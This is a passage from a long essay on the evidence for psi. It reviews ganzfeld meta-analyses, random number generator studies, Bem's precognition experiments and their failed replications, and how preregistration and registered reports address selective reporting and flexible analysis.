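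Kennedy thinks laboratories should also make it very difficult for one person working alone to cheat. After leaving parapsychology, he spent about twenty years in medical research, where a government auditor once asked him how he knew that a programmer had not changed the data. He explained that the laboratory had sent a second copy to someone else and a third person had compared the two. Nobody took this as an accusation, and the checks also caught a surprising number of honest mistakes. Rhine had recommended a similar rule for parapsychology, but Kennedy wrote in 2017 that the field had not followed it in recent decades.

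## Repeatability: the ganzfeld experiments and meta-analysis

By the early 1980s critics and proponents agreed that parapsychology needed results other laboratories could repeat, but nobody had settled what would count as a successful repetition. At a conference parapsychologists held on the problem in 1983, some speakers argued that exact repetition is uncommon in most sciences. The psychologist Susan Blackmore titled her contribution "Unrepeatability: Parapsychology's Only Finding".

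### What counts as a repetition

Utts described two invented professors to a university seminar and asked the audience to judge their results. Each professor has a theory predicting that people will succeed at some task more than 25 per cent of the time. Professor A tests 100 students and gets 33 successes, then tests another 100 and gets 36. Both results are significant. Professor B teaches small classes, so she runs ten studies of 10 to 40 students each, and none is significant. About twenty people in the audience thought A had demonstrated his theory, and one thought B had.

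But A had 69 successes in 200 trials and B had 71. The combined trials give a p-value of 0.0017 for A and 0.0006 for B, so B has slightly stronger evidence. B's studies individually missed significance only because they were so small.

Utts drew the same lesson from the aspirin trial, in which 0.9 per cent of the people taking aspirin had heart attacks, compared with 1.7 per cent of those taking a placebo. She showed her audience two imaginary repetitions. One had nearly identical percentages but too few people for the result to be statistically significant (p = 0.11). The other was highly significant but showed a much bigger benefit than was consistent with the original data. The audience chose the second as the better repetition. She thinks they were wrong and that a repetition succeeds if it finds an effect of about the same size.

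Her arithmetic is right, but it depends on her stipulation that B fixed the size of each study in advance and reported all ten. Readers of a real journal cannot be sure of either, and a researcher who runs ten small studies has ten chances to leave a disappointing one unpublished.

Adding up B's trials also doesn't correct errors that all ten studies share. If she sighs whenever a student is about to choose wrongly, she will raise the success rate in every class, and a larger total will only make the result look more certain. A second professor with a different room, equipment and habits probably won't make the same mistake, so independent repetition guards against shared errors as well as luck.

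*Meta-analysis* is the statistical combination of many studies of one question. Researchers decide which studies qualify, calculate an effect size for each, and average the effect sizes, usually giving more weight to larger studies. They also check whether the results vary more than chance would explain and whether unsuccessful studies seem to be missing. The ganzfeld experiments have received more of this analysis than any others in parapsychology.

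### How a ganzfeld session works

Honorton's reason for using the ganzfeld was that psi, if it exists, might be a weak signal that ordinary sights and sounds drown out. That is the purpose of the ping-pong balls and the white noise. The rest of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Before the experiment begins, the researchers sort pictures or film clips into sets of four, making the four as different from one another as they can.
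2. Once the receiver is in a soundproof room, a random process picks one set and one target from it for the sender.
3. Somebody records the receiver's description and keeps it where nobody can alter it later.
4. The receiver ranks all four items by how well they match the description. The experimenter who helps does not know which one is the target, and the items should be duplicates that the sender has never handled.
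5. If the receiver ranked the target first, the session is a *direct hit*.

Researchers can also leave out the sender, which makes the experiment a test of clairvoyance, or pick the target after the ranking, which makes it a test of precognition. They can score the results by counting direct hits, adding up the ranks that the targets received, or using some other measure. In the early years, different laboratories used different measures.

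### Hyman and Honorton count the same experiments

Hyman and Honorton each set out to analyse every reported ganzfeld experiment. They argued about the results at a meeting in 1982 and published their analyses in the *Journal of Parapsychology* in 1985. The material consisted of 34 reports by 47 authors. Honorton counted 42 experiments in them, of which 23, or 55 per cent, were statistically significant, compared with the 5 per cent or so that chance should produce.

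Hyman thought both percentages were wrong. When a report covered several conditions, he counted each as a study, which gave him 80 studies with 25 successes, or 31 per cent. He also argued that studies would succeed by chance much more often than 5 per cent of the time, because an experimenter with several ways of scoring can report whichever one works. In a simulation with four common measures, at least one was significant 22 per cent of the time. Other kinds of flexibility would raise the figure, and he concluded that it was probably close to the observed 31 per cent.

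Honorton responded by using a single measure, direct hits, which the first published ganzfeld study had used. He found 28 studies that reported it. Twelve of the 28 were significant, the average hit rate was 38 per cent, and six of the ten independent investigators had significant results. This is a good but incomplete answer to Hyman's simulation, because fourteen studies were excluded for not reporting direct hits, and a researcher who found few direct hits had a reason to report something else.

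Utts regards most of the argument about percentages as a distraction, for the reason Professor B illustrates. She took the 24 studies that reported direct hits and had a 25 per cent chance rate. Thirteen of them were "failures", but together they had 106 hits in 367 sessions, or 29 per cent, which just reaches statistical significance.

Hyman also worried about unpublished failures. Robert Rosenthal calculated that it would take 423 unreported studies averaging exactly chance to cancel the combined result of the 28 studies. That estimate is too favorable to Honorton, because if people publish their significant results and file the rest, the filed studies will average slightly below chance, and about 130 of them would cancel the result. But 130 is still a lot for a field with only a few laboratories, in which each session takes over an hour.

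The argument about flaws was less conclusive. Hyman rated the studies for twelve faults, such as inadequate randomisation or the lack of a duplicate set of pictures, and found that studies with more faults tended to have better results. He then picked the three faults most closely related to success and calculated that a study without them would have a hit rate of 27 per cent, close to chance. The psychometrician David Saunders, whom Honorton had asked to check this, called the analysis meaningless because Hyman had chosen the best-fitting of 84 possible sets of three faults.

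Monica Harris and Rosenthal later analysed Hyman's own ratings differently and found no relation between faults and results. The faults may still have mattered, because with so few studies, most of them small, the analysis could easily have missed a real relation. Honorton accepted that the faults existed, and Rosenthal himself lowered his estimate of the true hit rate from 38 per cent to about a third to allow for faults and missing studies.

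### The joint communiqué and the automated sessions

Hyman and Honorton were each preparing another round of criticism when they met at a conference in 1986 and found that they agreed on much. They instead published a joint communiqué, in which Hyman accepted that selective reporting and multiple analysis could not reasonably explain the overall result. They still disagreed about whether the result was evidence for psi, and they left the verdict to future experiments by "a broader range of investigators and according to more stringent standards".

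They then spelled out the standards. Experimenters should block every kind of sensory leakage, test and document their method of randomisation, and describe the judging fully. Experimenters should also decide the number of sessions and the type of experiment in advance, and allow for multiple analyses in their statistics.

Honorton had already begun building an automated version of the experiment. A computer chose the target and played it on a television in the sender's soundproof room. The receiver rated four clips or pictures on another screen, and the computer stored the ratings before it revealed the target. Between 1983 and 1989, when the money ran out, eight experimenters ran 355 sessions with 241 receivers, and all the sessions were reported. Utts reports 122 hits, a rate of 34 per cent, with a p-value of 0.00005.

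One series of 25 sessions had a 64 per cent hit rate. Without it, the total is 106 hits in 330 sessions, or 32 per cent, which is close to the figure Bem and Honorton published in 1994. It is also close to Rosenthal's reduced estimate from the older studies, which is the kind of agreement Utts asks for. Several series ended before reaching their planned size, but optional stopping does not seem to explain the excess, because the completed series, excluding the unusual one, had a 31 per cent hit rate.

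Film clips produced a higher hit rate than still pictures (40 per cent against 27), as Honorton's team had predicted. Hyman noticed that receivers did better with clips that had already served as targets in earlier sessions, and he suspected that the video equipment might somehow be giving clues. Nobody showed how it did so, but all eight experimenters had used the same equipment in the same laboratory. Having several experimenters gave some protection against one person's carelessness, but it could not rule out a fault in the equipment they shared.

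### Milton and Wiseman, and the analyses that followed

Other laboratories had meanwhile been running ganzfeld experiments under the guidelines. Julie Milton of Edinburgh and Richard Wiseman of Hertfordshire pooled 30 of these studies, from seven laboratories, published between 1987 and February 1997. Milton and Wiseman (1999), published in the same journal as Bem and Honorton, reported that the studies did not confirm the effect. The average effect size was 0.013 (p = 0.24).

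This was the test that Hyman and Honorton had asked for, and proponents disputed it in several ways. Utts pooled all the sessions and found 327 hits in 1,198, or 27 per cent (p = 0.036). Pooling gave larger studies more influence, whereas Milton and Wiseman had weighted all studies equally, so a study of ten sessions counted as much as one of a hundred. When proponents added ten studies published after the closing date, the average became significant again. Both analyses are defensible, but proponents made them after seeing a disappointing result.

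Even on Utts's count, the new studies had a hit rate well below that of the old ones. If the true rate had been 32 per cent, Milton and Wiseman's sessions should have produced about 383 hits, 56 more than they did, and luck would hardly ever cause so large a shortfall. But Honorton's 32 per cent was uncertain by several points, and allowing for this, the gap between the two sets of data is not quite significant, as Storm and Ertel (2001) also found. A true rate of about 28 per cent would fit both sets reasonably well, and so would no psi at all combined with a small bias in Honorton's laboratory.

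Storm and Ertel then pooled 79 studies published from 1974 to 1996 and got a highly significant result. Milton and Wiseman replied that this ignored the well-known faults of the early experiments. They were right to object, since the purpose of the 1986 standards was to replace those experiments with better ones.

In 2010 Lance Storm, Patrizio Tressoldi and Lorenzo Di Risio continued Milton and Wiseman's work by collecting 30 studies published between March 1997 and 2008. After removing one unusually successful study, they found a hit rate of 32 per cent over about 1,500 sessions.

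| Analysis | Studies included | Hit rate | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorton, 1985 | 28 early studies that reported direct hits | 38% | 0.28 |
| Bem and Honorton, 1994 | Automated sessions in Honorton's laboratory, without the unusual series | 32% | 0.16 |
| Milton and Wiseman, 1999 | 30 studies from seven laboratories, 1987 to February 1997 | 27% | 0.01 |
| Storm and Ertel, 2001 | 79 studies, 1974 to 1996 | 31% | 0.14 |
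| Storm and colleagues, 2010 | 29 studies, March 1997 to 2008 | 32% | 0.14 |

Hyman called the overall evidence contradictory and elusive. Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio, in *A Meta-Analysis With Nothing to Hide*, accused him of telling only part of the story. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder and two colleagues reanalysed the 2010 data and agreed that there was an effect. They thought poor randomisation might explain it, because effects were larger in studies where a person chose the target by hand than in those where a computer did. Storm's group replied that Rouder had mixed different categories of study. They also had a finding that was more useful for planning experiments. The average effect was 0.26 in studies that selected participants for things like meditation, artistic ability or belief in psi, and 0.05 in studies that took anyone.

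### The registered meta-analysis

Tressoldi and Storm later pooled the ganzfeld literature, after a journal had reviewed their plan. The plan, *Stage 1 Registered Report* (2021), covered peer-reviewed studies up to June 2020. The latest version of the results, from May 2024, extends to December 2020 and includes conference proceedings. Studies needed more than two participants, properly randomized targets, and enough information to count hits. The analysis included 113 results from 78 studies by 46 principal investigators.

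Registering a plan helps less here than for an experiment because the data already existed. Tressoldi and Storm had published analyses of much of the data, so they knew roughly what to expect.

They found an average effect of 0.074, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.12. That corresponds to a hit rate of about 28 per cent, where chance is 25. Tressoldi and Storm give 6.8 points above chance, but this is a simple average that counts a study of four sessions as much as one of 138. The 245 sessions they recommend for an experiment would be about enough if the true rate were near 32 per cent, but at 28 per cent it would take more than 1,100.

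An earlier version of the paper put the effect at 0.099. A reviewer, Michel-Ange Amorim, a cognitive scientist at Université Paris-Saclay, tried to reproduce the analysis and found errors in the code. He also found that the authors had divided by the number of participants instead of the number of sessions, which exaggerates positive results when people take part more than once. They corrected this in the later version.

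Some of his reservations in *Review of "Stage 2 Registered Report"* still apply to the latest version:

- Tressoldi and Storm did not rate the quality of the studies. They used the level of peer review as a substitute, and found almost identical effects in journals and conference proceedings. This is weak evidence about quality, because a referee can only judge what an experimenter writes down.
- Their Bayesian analysis began by assuming an effect of around 0.1. That figure came from earlier meta-analyses of many of the same studies, so Amorim called the reasoning circular.
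- The average is sensitive to publication bias. Tressoldi and Storm now say that it would fall to 0.01, which is practically nothing, if significant results were four times as likely as others to be published. Amorim cites an estimate of 4.7 for meta-analyses in leading psychology journals, so an ordinary amount of bias would be enough.

Proponents can fairly reply that parapsychology journals have officially welcomed negative results since 1975, and that only 30 of the 113 results were significant, so the field does publish failures. But 30 is more than one would expect. Tressoldi and Storm put the median power of the studies at 0.088, so if every study were measuring the same small effect, only about ten to fifteen should have been significant. Either some experiments had much larger effects than others, or some failures are missing, or experimenters had some freedom in how they ran and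 scored their studies.

Using a weighting method that copes better with missing small studies, Amorim also found practically no effect in the studies before 1987 (0.008) and a significant one in those after 1986 (0.069). This is awkward for critics, because if faults had produced the hits, better controls should have made them disappear. However, the range for the early studies was very wide, and Honorton had found a 38 per cent hit rate in much the same early literature. It is hard to base an argument for either side on an average that changes that much with the weighting.

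The neuroscientist Pavo Orepic refused to approve the paper at the second version. The two other reviewers at that stage approved it with reservations.

### Trials planned in advance

Caroline Watt, who holds the Edinburgh chair funded by Koestler's bequest, wanted to avoid arguing about old studies. She registered a meta-analysis of studies that nobody had yet run and fixed the rules for inclusion beforehand. The first experiment to qualify, reported in *Testing Precognition and Alterations of Consciousness with Selected Participants in the Ganzfeld* (Watt, Dawson and colleagues, 2020), tested 60 people chosen for creativity, belief in psi, or experience of meditation or a similar practice.

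The researchers used a precognition design, in which the computer selected the target only after it had stored the receiver's ratings on a separate server. No one could leak the target to the receiver, because there was no sender and the target had not yet been chosen. A programmer with no connection to the parapsychology unit held the only password to the server.

Sixty sessions produced 22 hits, or 37 per cent, with a p-value of 0.03. During the experiment, a colleague told Watt that the computer had lost some of the ratings in four sessions. She decided to count those sessions before knowing how they had turned out, and three of them were hits. Without the four sessions, the result would have been 19 hits in 56, with a p-value of about 0.09. Deciding blind was the right way to handle the problem, but the episode shows how little evidence a single experiment of 60 sessions can provide.

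A larger trial followed, with 240 selected participants in three waves. Watt and Pooley, in *Ganzfeld ESP Research*, reported a hit rate of 27 per cent after the first wave and said that the registered plan was to analyse all 240 sessions together. The full trial produced 72 hits, or 30 per cent. Watt, in *Ganzfeld ESP research*, gives a p-value of 0.043, using the planned one-sided test for above-chance scoring. With 71 hits, the result would not have been significant. An independent programmer she hired to test the software found no error that could have inflated the score.

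Together the two trials have 94 hits in 300 sessions. Chance alone would produce at least that many about once in 125 attempts. This is better evidence than the older studies with unknown histories, because Watt set the number of sessions in advance and reported all the results. But the odds are much less extreme than those in the old meta-analyses, and all the data come from one research unit. Another laboratory would need to run several hundred sessions to check the result.

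### Small studies and random number generators

Electronic random number generators produce a stream of ones and zeros. The way missing studies can distort an average is easiest to see in research with these machines, because some studies use a few hundred digits while others use many millions.

Suppose that minds have no effect on such machines, and that researchers report only significant results. To be significant, a study of 100 digits needs at least 59 per cent in the intended direction, a study of 10,000 needs about 50.8 per cent, and a study of a million needs about 50.08 per cent. The published effect will therefore seem to shrink steadily as studies get larger. If researchers report everything, small studies will scatter widely around the true value and large ones will cluster near it, but the average will be about the same at every size.

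In 1989 Dean Radin and Roger Nelson pooled 597 experimental studies and 235 control runs in which nobody tried to influence the machine. Utts describes the average effect as very small but significantly above that of the controls. It amounts to fewer than two extra hits in 10,000 digits. Radin and Nelson found no sign that better studies had smaller effects, and estimated that between 200 and 1,000 studies had gone unreported.

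In Radin and Diane Ferrari's analysis of dice experiments, the better studies had smaller effects once larger studies counted for more. Journals had also published more non-significant dice studies after 1975, when the official publication policy changed. Radin and Ferrari, who were sympathetic to psi, concluded that the older literature was suspect.

Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller (2006) then returned to random number generators in *Examining Psychokinesis*, a meta-analysis of 380 studies. They found a significant average effect of only a few thousandths of a percentage point, with much larger effects in small studies than in large ones. Combined, the three largest studies showed a slight effect in the opposite direction to the one participants had intended. Bösch and colleagues simulated a literature with no psychokinesis in which researchers were more likely to publish significant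 results. The simulation, which required roughly 1,500 unpublished studies, reproduced the small average effect, the wide variation between studies and the smaller effects in larger studies.

Radin and other proponents thought 1,500 unpublished studies was an absurd number for such a small field. They also argued that psychokinesis might influence the outcome of a whole study, however many digits it used, in which case the effect per digit would be smaller in larger studies. This is logically possible, but it gives up the simplest way of telling a real effect from publication bias, so it would have to be tested another way. Bösch and colleagues had shown that the published pattern does not require psychokinesis, though not that the 1,500 studies existed.

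A direct repetition avoided the problem of missing studies. Since 1979 Robert Jahn, a former dean of engineering at Princeton University, had run a laboratory where volunteers tried to push a generator's output up, push it down, or leave it alone. Over twelve years the difference between the "up" and "down" runs had grown to nearly four standard deviations. In 1996 his laboratory joined groups at Freiburg and Giessen in Germany to repeat the experiment with 227 participants. All three used the same kind of generator and similar procedures, and each collected 750,000 trials of 200 digits, divided equally among the three instructions.

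*Mind/Machine Interaction Consortium* (Jahn et al., 2000) reported a difference in the intended direction at all three laboratories, but it was about a tenth of the original size and far from statistically significant. The Princeton laboratory had failed to repeat its own effect. Jahn's group then pointed to unusual patterns elsewhere in the data, but the experiment had not been designed to find them.

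This failure is stronger evidence than a typical one because the laboratories had agreed on the method beforehand, the people reporting it had hoped for the opposite result, and the total amount of data was similar to the original. It is still a failure by Utts's standard, which compares effect sizes and ignores the p-value.

### What pooling can establish

A meta-analysis can show that luck alone did not produce a set of published results. Hyman conceded in 1986 that this was true of the early ganzfeld studies. A meta-analysis can also show roughly how large a new experiment should be and suggest conditions to try. Storm's comparison of selected and unselected participants, for example, suggested conditions for Watt to try.

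Meta-analysis is poor at identifying a small bias that many studies share. An ordinary clue to the target in about four sessions out of a hundred could raise the ganzfeld hit rate from 25 to 28 per cent. Averaging more such studies would make the 28 per cent estimate more precise but would not make the clue any less likely. Quality ratings are supposed to deal with this, but Hyman and Honorton could not agree on the ratings, and raters who already know a study's results can be influenced by them, even unintentionally.

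The choice of studies raises the same difficulty. Pooley (2024), in *Optimising methodological practices within psychology*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Watt, found that reviewers of the ganzfeld experiments reached different conclusions partly because they included different studies. A reviewer can reasonably close the list in February 1997 or two years later, keep or drop an outlier, and count each study or each session. But anyone making these choices now has some idea of how they will affect the result.

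Psi Encyclopedia's *Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology* presents the pooled results as major evidence for psi, and says that their apparent success has made sceptics doubt meta-analysis itself. Proponents find this unfair, since psychologists use similar methods to support uncontroversial claims. They are right to ask for consistency, but the same doubts are reasonable about those claims too if the studies were small, failed studies may have gone unreported, and the authors chose the rules for the analysis after seeing the data.

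Watt's registered meta-analysis deals with most of these objections, because it sets the rules before the experiments take place and counts only studies registered in advance. But it can't provide independent laboratories to run the experiments. Honorton and Hyman asked for a broader range of investigators in 1986. Testing for a hit rate of 28 or 30 per cent in this way would require several teams, including some who expect to find nothing, each running hundreds of sessions of an hour or more.

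## Bem's experiments and the use of preregistration

By the time Watt registered her ganzfeld trials, many psychologists were asking for preregistration in their own field. One reason was Bem's 2011 paper, in which students guessed which of two curtains hid a picture. It appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in his field. Medical Xpress (2010) quoted Charles Judd, head of the editorial board responsible for the paper, as saying that "some of our most trusted reviewers" had read it. The editors planned to print a sceptical editorial alongside it and hoped that other researchers would repeat the experiments.

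### Familiar experiments run backwards

Bem reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. He took effects that psychologists already knew well and reversed the order of events, so that each participant responded first and the supposed cause came afterwards. Experiment 1 worked as follows:

1. A hundred Cornell students, half of them women, signed up for a computer test of ESP. The experimenter warned them that some of the pictures would be sexually explicit.
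2. Each student answered two questions, one of them about how easily they got bored, and then relaxed for three minutes with new-age music and a picture of the stars.
3. The screen showed two curtains, and the student clicked on the one that seemed to have a picture behind it.
4. Only then did the computer choose a picture and place it at random on the left or the right. The student's curtain opened to show either the picture or a blank wall.
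5. The student did this 36 times. In 40 of the sessions 12 of the pictures were erotic, and in the other 60 sessions 18 were.

Forty students did 12 erotic trials each and 60 did 18, for a total of 1,560. They found the picture in 828 of these trials, or 53.1 per cent, which is 48 more than expected by chance (p = 0.01). With the other pictures they scored 49.8 per cent. Bem argued that a faulty random number generator could not explain the result, because the computer had mixed the two kinds of trial at random and only the erotic ones gave scores above chance.

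Some of the other experiments were less like guessing games. In an ordinary priming experiment, a word such as "beautiful" or "ugly" flashes on the screen just before a picture, and people are quicker to judge the picture pleasant or unpleasant if the word matches it. Bem flashed the word after the judgement, and his students were still about 15 milliseconds faster when it matched. In the last two experiments, students saw 48 words, typed as many as they could remember, and then practised 24 of them that the computer had just picked at random. They had remembered slightly more of the words they were about to practise than of the other 24.

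Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. The average effect size was a Cohen's d of 0.22, which is the average departure from chance divided by the standard deviation of the participants' scores.

Bem deliberately chose methods that his readers used themselves. He recruited students through his department's sign-up system, tested them on a desktop computer, and analysed their scores with a t-test, which psychology students learn in their first statistics course. In his experience, complicated statistics made readers trust a psi experiment less, because they suspected that the complexity hid a flaw.

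This left psychologists who did not believe in precognition in an awkward position. The journal printed a comment by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues directly after the paper. Its main implication, Wiseman and Watt (2026) write in *Study preregistration*, was that Bem's methods were so similar to those of mainstream psychology that if they had produced spurious results for him, they had probably done so for many others. Such worries had attracted little attention since psychologists first raised them in the 1960s, but other evidence soon supported them. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project*, researchers who repeated a hundred published psychology studies reported in 2015 that only 36 per cent of the attempts had succeeded.

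### How flexible choices produce positive results

*Questionable research practices* are flexible choices in collecting, analysing or reporting data that produce false positive results without outright fraud. They include optional stopping, trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked, and presenting a pattern found in the data as if one had predicted it. A researcher can do all of this in good faith, since each choice may seem reasonable at the time.

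Critics found room for such choices in Bem's paper, though this does not prove that he made them. He wrote that he had set a minimum of 100 sessions for every experiment, but Experiment 9 had only 50 participants and 25 control sessions. It also had the largest effect, 0.42, while the largest experiment, with 200 students, had the smallest, 0.09. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, note that critics took this pattern as a sign of optional stopping. An effect must be at least about 0.24 to be significant with 50 participants, but only about 0.12 with 200, so a researcher who stops collecting data once the result is significant will get larger effects from smaller experiments. Bem attributed the result of Experiment 9 to an extra practice exercise he had added.

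Bem could also look for an effect in several parts of his data. In Experiment 1, students who said they were easily bored and did not enjoy seeing films again scored 57.6 per cent on the erotic trials, while the rest scored at chance. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the program also recorded details that Bem did not mention, such as age, test anxiety and how friendly the participant seemed to the experimenter. Nobody outside the laboratory knows whether he compared these with the scores. If he did, he had more chances of getting a significant result by luck, as in the ganzfeld studies that had several ways of scoring.

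Bem counted only results in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. Otherwise, Experiment 8 would have had a p-value of 0.058, which is not significant. He and his colleagues defended the choice by saying that Experiment 9, for example, repeated an effect from Experiment 8. Ritchie and colleagues reply that he had used the same kind of test in Experiment 8, before there was an effect to repeat.

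The memory experiments had a more ordinary fault. When a student typed "ctt", the person who decided whether it meant "cat" could see whether "cat" was one of the practised words. Bem acknowledged this and said the spelling corrections had made very little difference.

Bem had anticipated some of the criticism. He analysed Experiment 2 in four ways and got p-values between 0.007 and 0.010, so at least that result did not depend on which analysis he chose. He also published a failed test of one of his own ideas. In Experiments 5 and 6, he noticed that students had tended not to choose neutral pictures that the computer would later flash ten times (46.8 per cent, p = 0.04), and he suggested that boredom was working backwards in time. When he tested this on 200 new students in Experiment 7, the rate was 49.1 per cent, which was not significant. Bem blamed a change in the procedure, since he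 had shown the pictures openly instead of flashing them too fast to notice. But a pattern picked out of the data because it looked interesting will usually shrink in new data even if the procedure stays the same.

*Preregistration* is meant to prevent these problems. Before collecting any data, the researchers publish a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the number of participants, the rules for excluding anyone, and the analysis. Readers can then compare the plan with the report. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, so failed experiments get published too. Neither precaution fixes flaws in the experiment itself, such as a window reflection that lets students see the answer.

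### Independent repetitions

Ritchie, Wiseman and French each repeated Experiment 9 at their own university (Edinburgh, Hertfordshire and Goldsmiths in London). They chose it because it had the largest effect and because Bem had said it should be one of the easiest to repeat. They registered their plans, used Bem's software, and tested 50 people each, as he had. They changed five of his 48 words for British participants (for example, "pantyhose" became "tights"). Two people who did not know which words the participants had practised corrected the participants' spelling.

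None of the three repetitions found the effect. Across all 150 participants, people remembered slightly fewer of the words they were going to practise than of the other words (p = 0.83). Three experiments of this size would almost certainly have detected a true effect as large as Bem's 0.42, and would have had about a three in four chance of detecting the 0.19 from Experiment 8. The researchers were sceptics, and some proponents think scepticism can spoil an experiment, but students or assistants ran two of the three repetitions and a computer ran most of the procedure. Muhmenthaler, Dubravac and Meier (2022) later repeated three of Bem's experiments over the internet with more than 2,000 participants and also found no sign of precognition.

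In a meta-analysis first circulated in 2014, Bem and three colleagues pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. The combined result was positive, and the probability of getting one at least that strong by chance was about one in eight billion. The team found little sign that unsuccessful studies were missing, and argued that many of the experiments were exact repetitions, which left the experimenters little freedom to change the method.

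Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, examined the list in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). He complained that it used "exact" very loosely and that its 90 experiments included Bem's own. One supposedly exact repetition dated from 2004, seven years before Bem's paper. The date can be explained, since Bem had presented early results at a conference in 2003. But the experiment used pictures of spiders and participants who were afraid of them, and Bem himself had called it a "conceptual replication" in 2011.

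Alexander then found seven experiments that were both exact repetitions and peer-reviewed. Three had positive effects between 0.27 and 0.29, two were close to zero, and two were clearly negative. Their simple average is 0.03. This is a small sample that a critic selected after seeing the results, so it does not refute the meta-analysis, but it does suggest that much of the evidence came from experiments that had not been peer-reviewed or that differed from Bem's.

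The most thorough repetition was the Transparent Psi Project, led by Zoltan Kekecs of Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a panel of 15 proponents, including Bem, and 14 opponents helped design it. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed that the method was sound. It also approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome, so that nobody could reinterpret the result later.

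They chose Experiment 1 because, in Bem's meta-analysis, its design had produced the largest effect, 0.14 over 14 studies. Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people whose data counted, which was more than twice as many as in those 14 studies together. The safeguards went well beyond registration:

- The program ran on one central server, and it sent the guesses straight to a public archive that kept a record of every change. An experimenter could not have altered the scores without leaving a trace.
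- Experimenters had to film themselves running a practice session correctly before they could test anyone.
- Outside auditors examined the software, the data and the films.
- Anyone, including the team, could watch the results accumulate online, but the team could draw a conclusion or stop only at five planned points, beginning at 37,836 erotic trials and ending at 136,080. They would stop early only if four different statistical tests all favoured the same answer.

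At the first of these points, all four tests favoured chance. Participants had found the picture in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 trials, about 40 fewer hits than chance predicts. Bem's hit rate would have produced about 1,160 more hits than chance predicts.

The researchers reported some minor problems. For instance, the server had been overwriting part of its access log, and for legal reasons they had used different erotic pictures from Bem's, a change the panel had accepted beforehand. The result is strong evidence that others cannot reproduce Bem's 53.1 per cent by following his procedure. It also makes a hidden flaw in the basic design a less likely explanation for his score, because a careful copy should have had the same flaw. The most likely remaining explanations are luck, flexible choices in the original laboratory, and some detail that the project changed, such as the random number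 generator. Bem had tested his generators by using them to produce the guesses as well, and those guesses scored at chance.

### An anomaly confirmed once

The statistician Andrew Gelman declined to join the Transparent Psi Project. According to Psi Encyclopedia, one of his reasons was that even a preregistered study has a 5 per cent chance of producing a significant result by luck, which would only add to the confusion. The project's risk of this was small, because its rules kept the probability of wrongly supporting precognition below two in ten thousand. But something very like what Gelman feared happened in a series of follow-up experiments.

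In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025), Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, including Kekecs, used the same program to test 26,483 people over the internet. They also ran sessions in which a random number generator made the guesses, to see what the system produced without a participant. This comes closer than most designs to the psi-free comparison that Alcock had found missing.

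In Study 1, participants found the erotic picture in 49.48 per cent of 37,836 trials. Bem had predicted a rate above 50 per cent, so this did not support him. But the researchers noticed how low the rate was, and a test that also counted deviations below 50 gave a p-value of 0.042. They had looked at six sets of trials, with different kinds of picture and feedback, and this was the only one with a p-value below 0.05. With six sets, chance alone produces at least one such result about a quarter of the time, so there was not yet any reason to take the low score seriously.

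They then registered the new hypothesis, that the rate would differ from 50 per cent in either direction, and calculated how many trials they needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they had seen, as critics had long asked parapsychologists to do. Study 2 had 127,000 erotic trials, and the hit rate was 49.65 per cent (p = 0.013), which was again below chance and differed from it by about as much as they expected. The participants' hit rate with neutral pictures did not differ significantly from chance, and neither did the random number generator's with either kind of picture.

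If Walleczek's team had stopped there, they could have reported a successful preregistered replication of an anomaly in psi research, which they say was almost unknown. Proponents could have explained the low score by saying that participants foresaw the erotic pictures and avoided them. Instead, the team ran Study 3, with 217,800 erotic trials, more than in Studies 1 and 2 combined. The hit rate was 50.07 per cent (p = 0.496).

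| Study | Erotic trials | Hit rate | p-value, counting both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.042 (not planned in advance) |
| Study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.013 |
| Study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.496 |

If the true rate had been 49.65 per cent, Study 3 should have produced about 760 fewer hits than chance predicts, but it produced about 150 more. A much weaker avoidance effect could still fit both studies, but then Study 2 would have overstated it. The project's erotic trials combined, including those from a second group of participants in Study 1 who scored 50.10 per cent, had a hit rate of 49.89 per cent. The p-value is about 0.16, so a result like this would not be unusual by chance.

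Nobody has identified the cause of the low score in Study 2, which Walleczek and colleagues call an "unidentified laboratory phenomenon". They think a statistical fluke or some other artefact is more plausible than psi. If psi does not exist, a p-value of 0.013 or lower occurs about once in 77 tests. That is rare for a single experiment, but researchers have run thousands of psi experiments, and a few of their confirmed results will also be flukes. Registration prevented the researchers from choosing a convenient hypothesis or sample size in Study 2, but it could not rule out a chance result, so a second, larger repetition was still worthwhile.

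### Registration in parapsychology before psychology

Parapsychologists had been discussing these problems for decades. In 1940, Rhine and his colleagues wrote about selecting data and running many analyses. In 1977, Wiklund showed how analyses chosen after the fact could produce illusory effects, more than thirty years before psychologists published a well-known demonstration of the same point.

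In 1976, after a fierce debate about failed studies going unpublished, the editors of the *European Journal of Parapsychology* introduced an early version of the registered report, which they kept until 1992. *Cortex*, the first psychology journal to accept registered reports, began doing so in 2013. Wiseman, Watt and a colleague later compared the registered reports in the parapsychology journal with its other papers. Researchers found support for 8.4 per cent of their hypotheses in the registered reports and 28.4 per cent in the others.

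In 2012 Watt and James Kennedy, one of the colleagues who had caught Levy, set up a public registry of study plans at Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit. They review each plan for a confirmatory study (one that tests a definite prediction) and have asked for changes to almost all of them. Once testing begins, a researcher cannot alter or withdraw the plan. On most psychology registries, hardly anyone checks the plans.

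Wiseman and Watt compared the registered studies with unregistered ones that appeared in the same nine journals between 2012 and 2025. The registered studies tested 100 hypotheses, of which 16 had significant support. The unregistered studies tested 204, of which 95, or 46.6 per cent, had significant support. Because one experiment can test several hypotheses, they also counted the experiments that supported at least one. This narrowed the gap, but it was still large, at 33 per cent of registered experiments against 63 per cent of unregistered ones.

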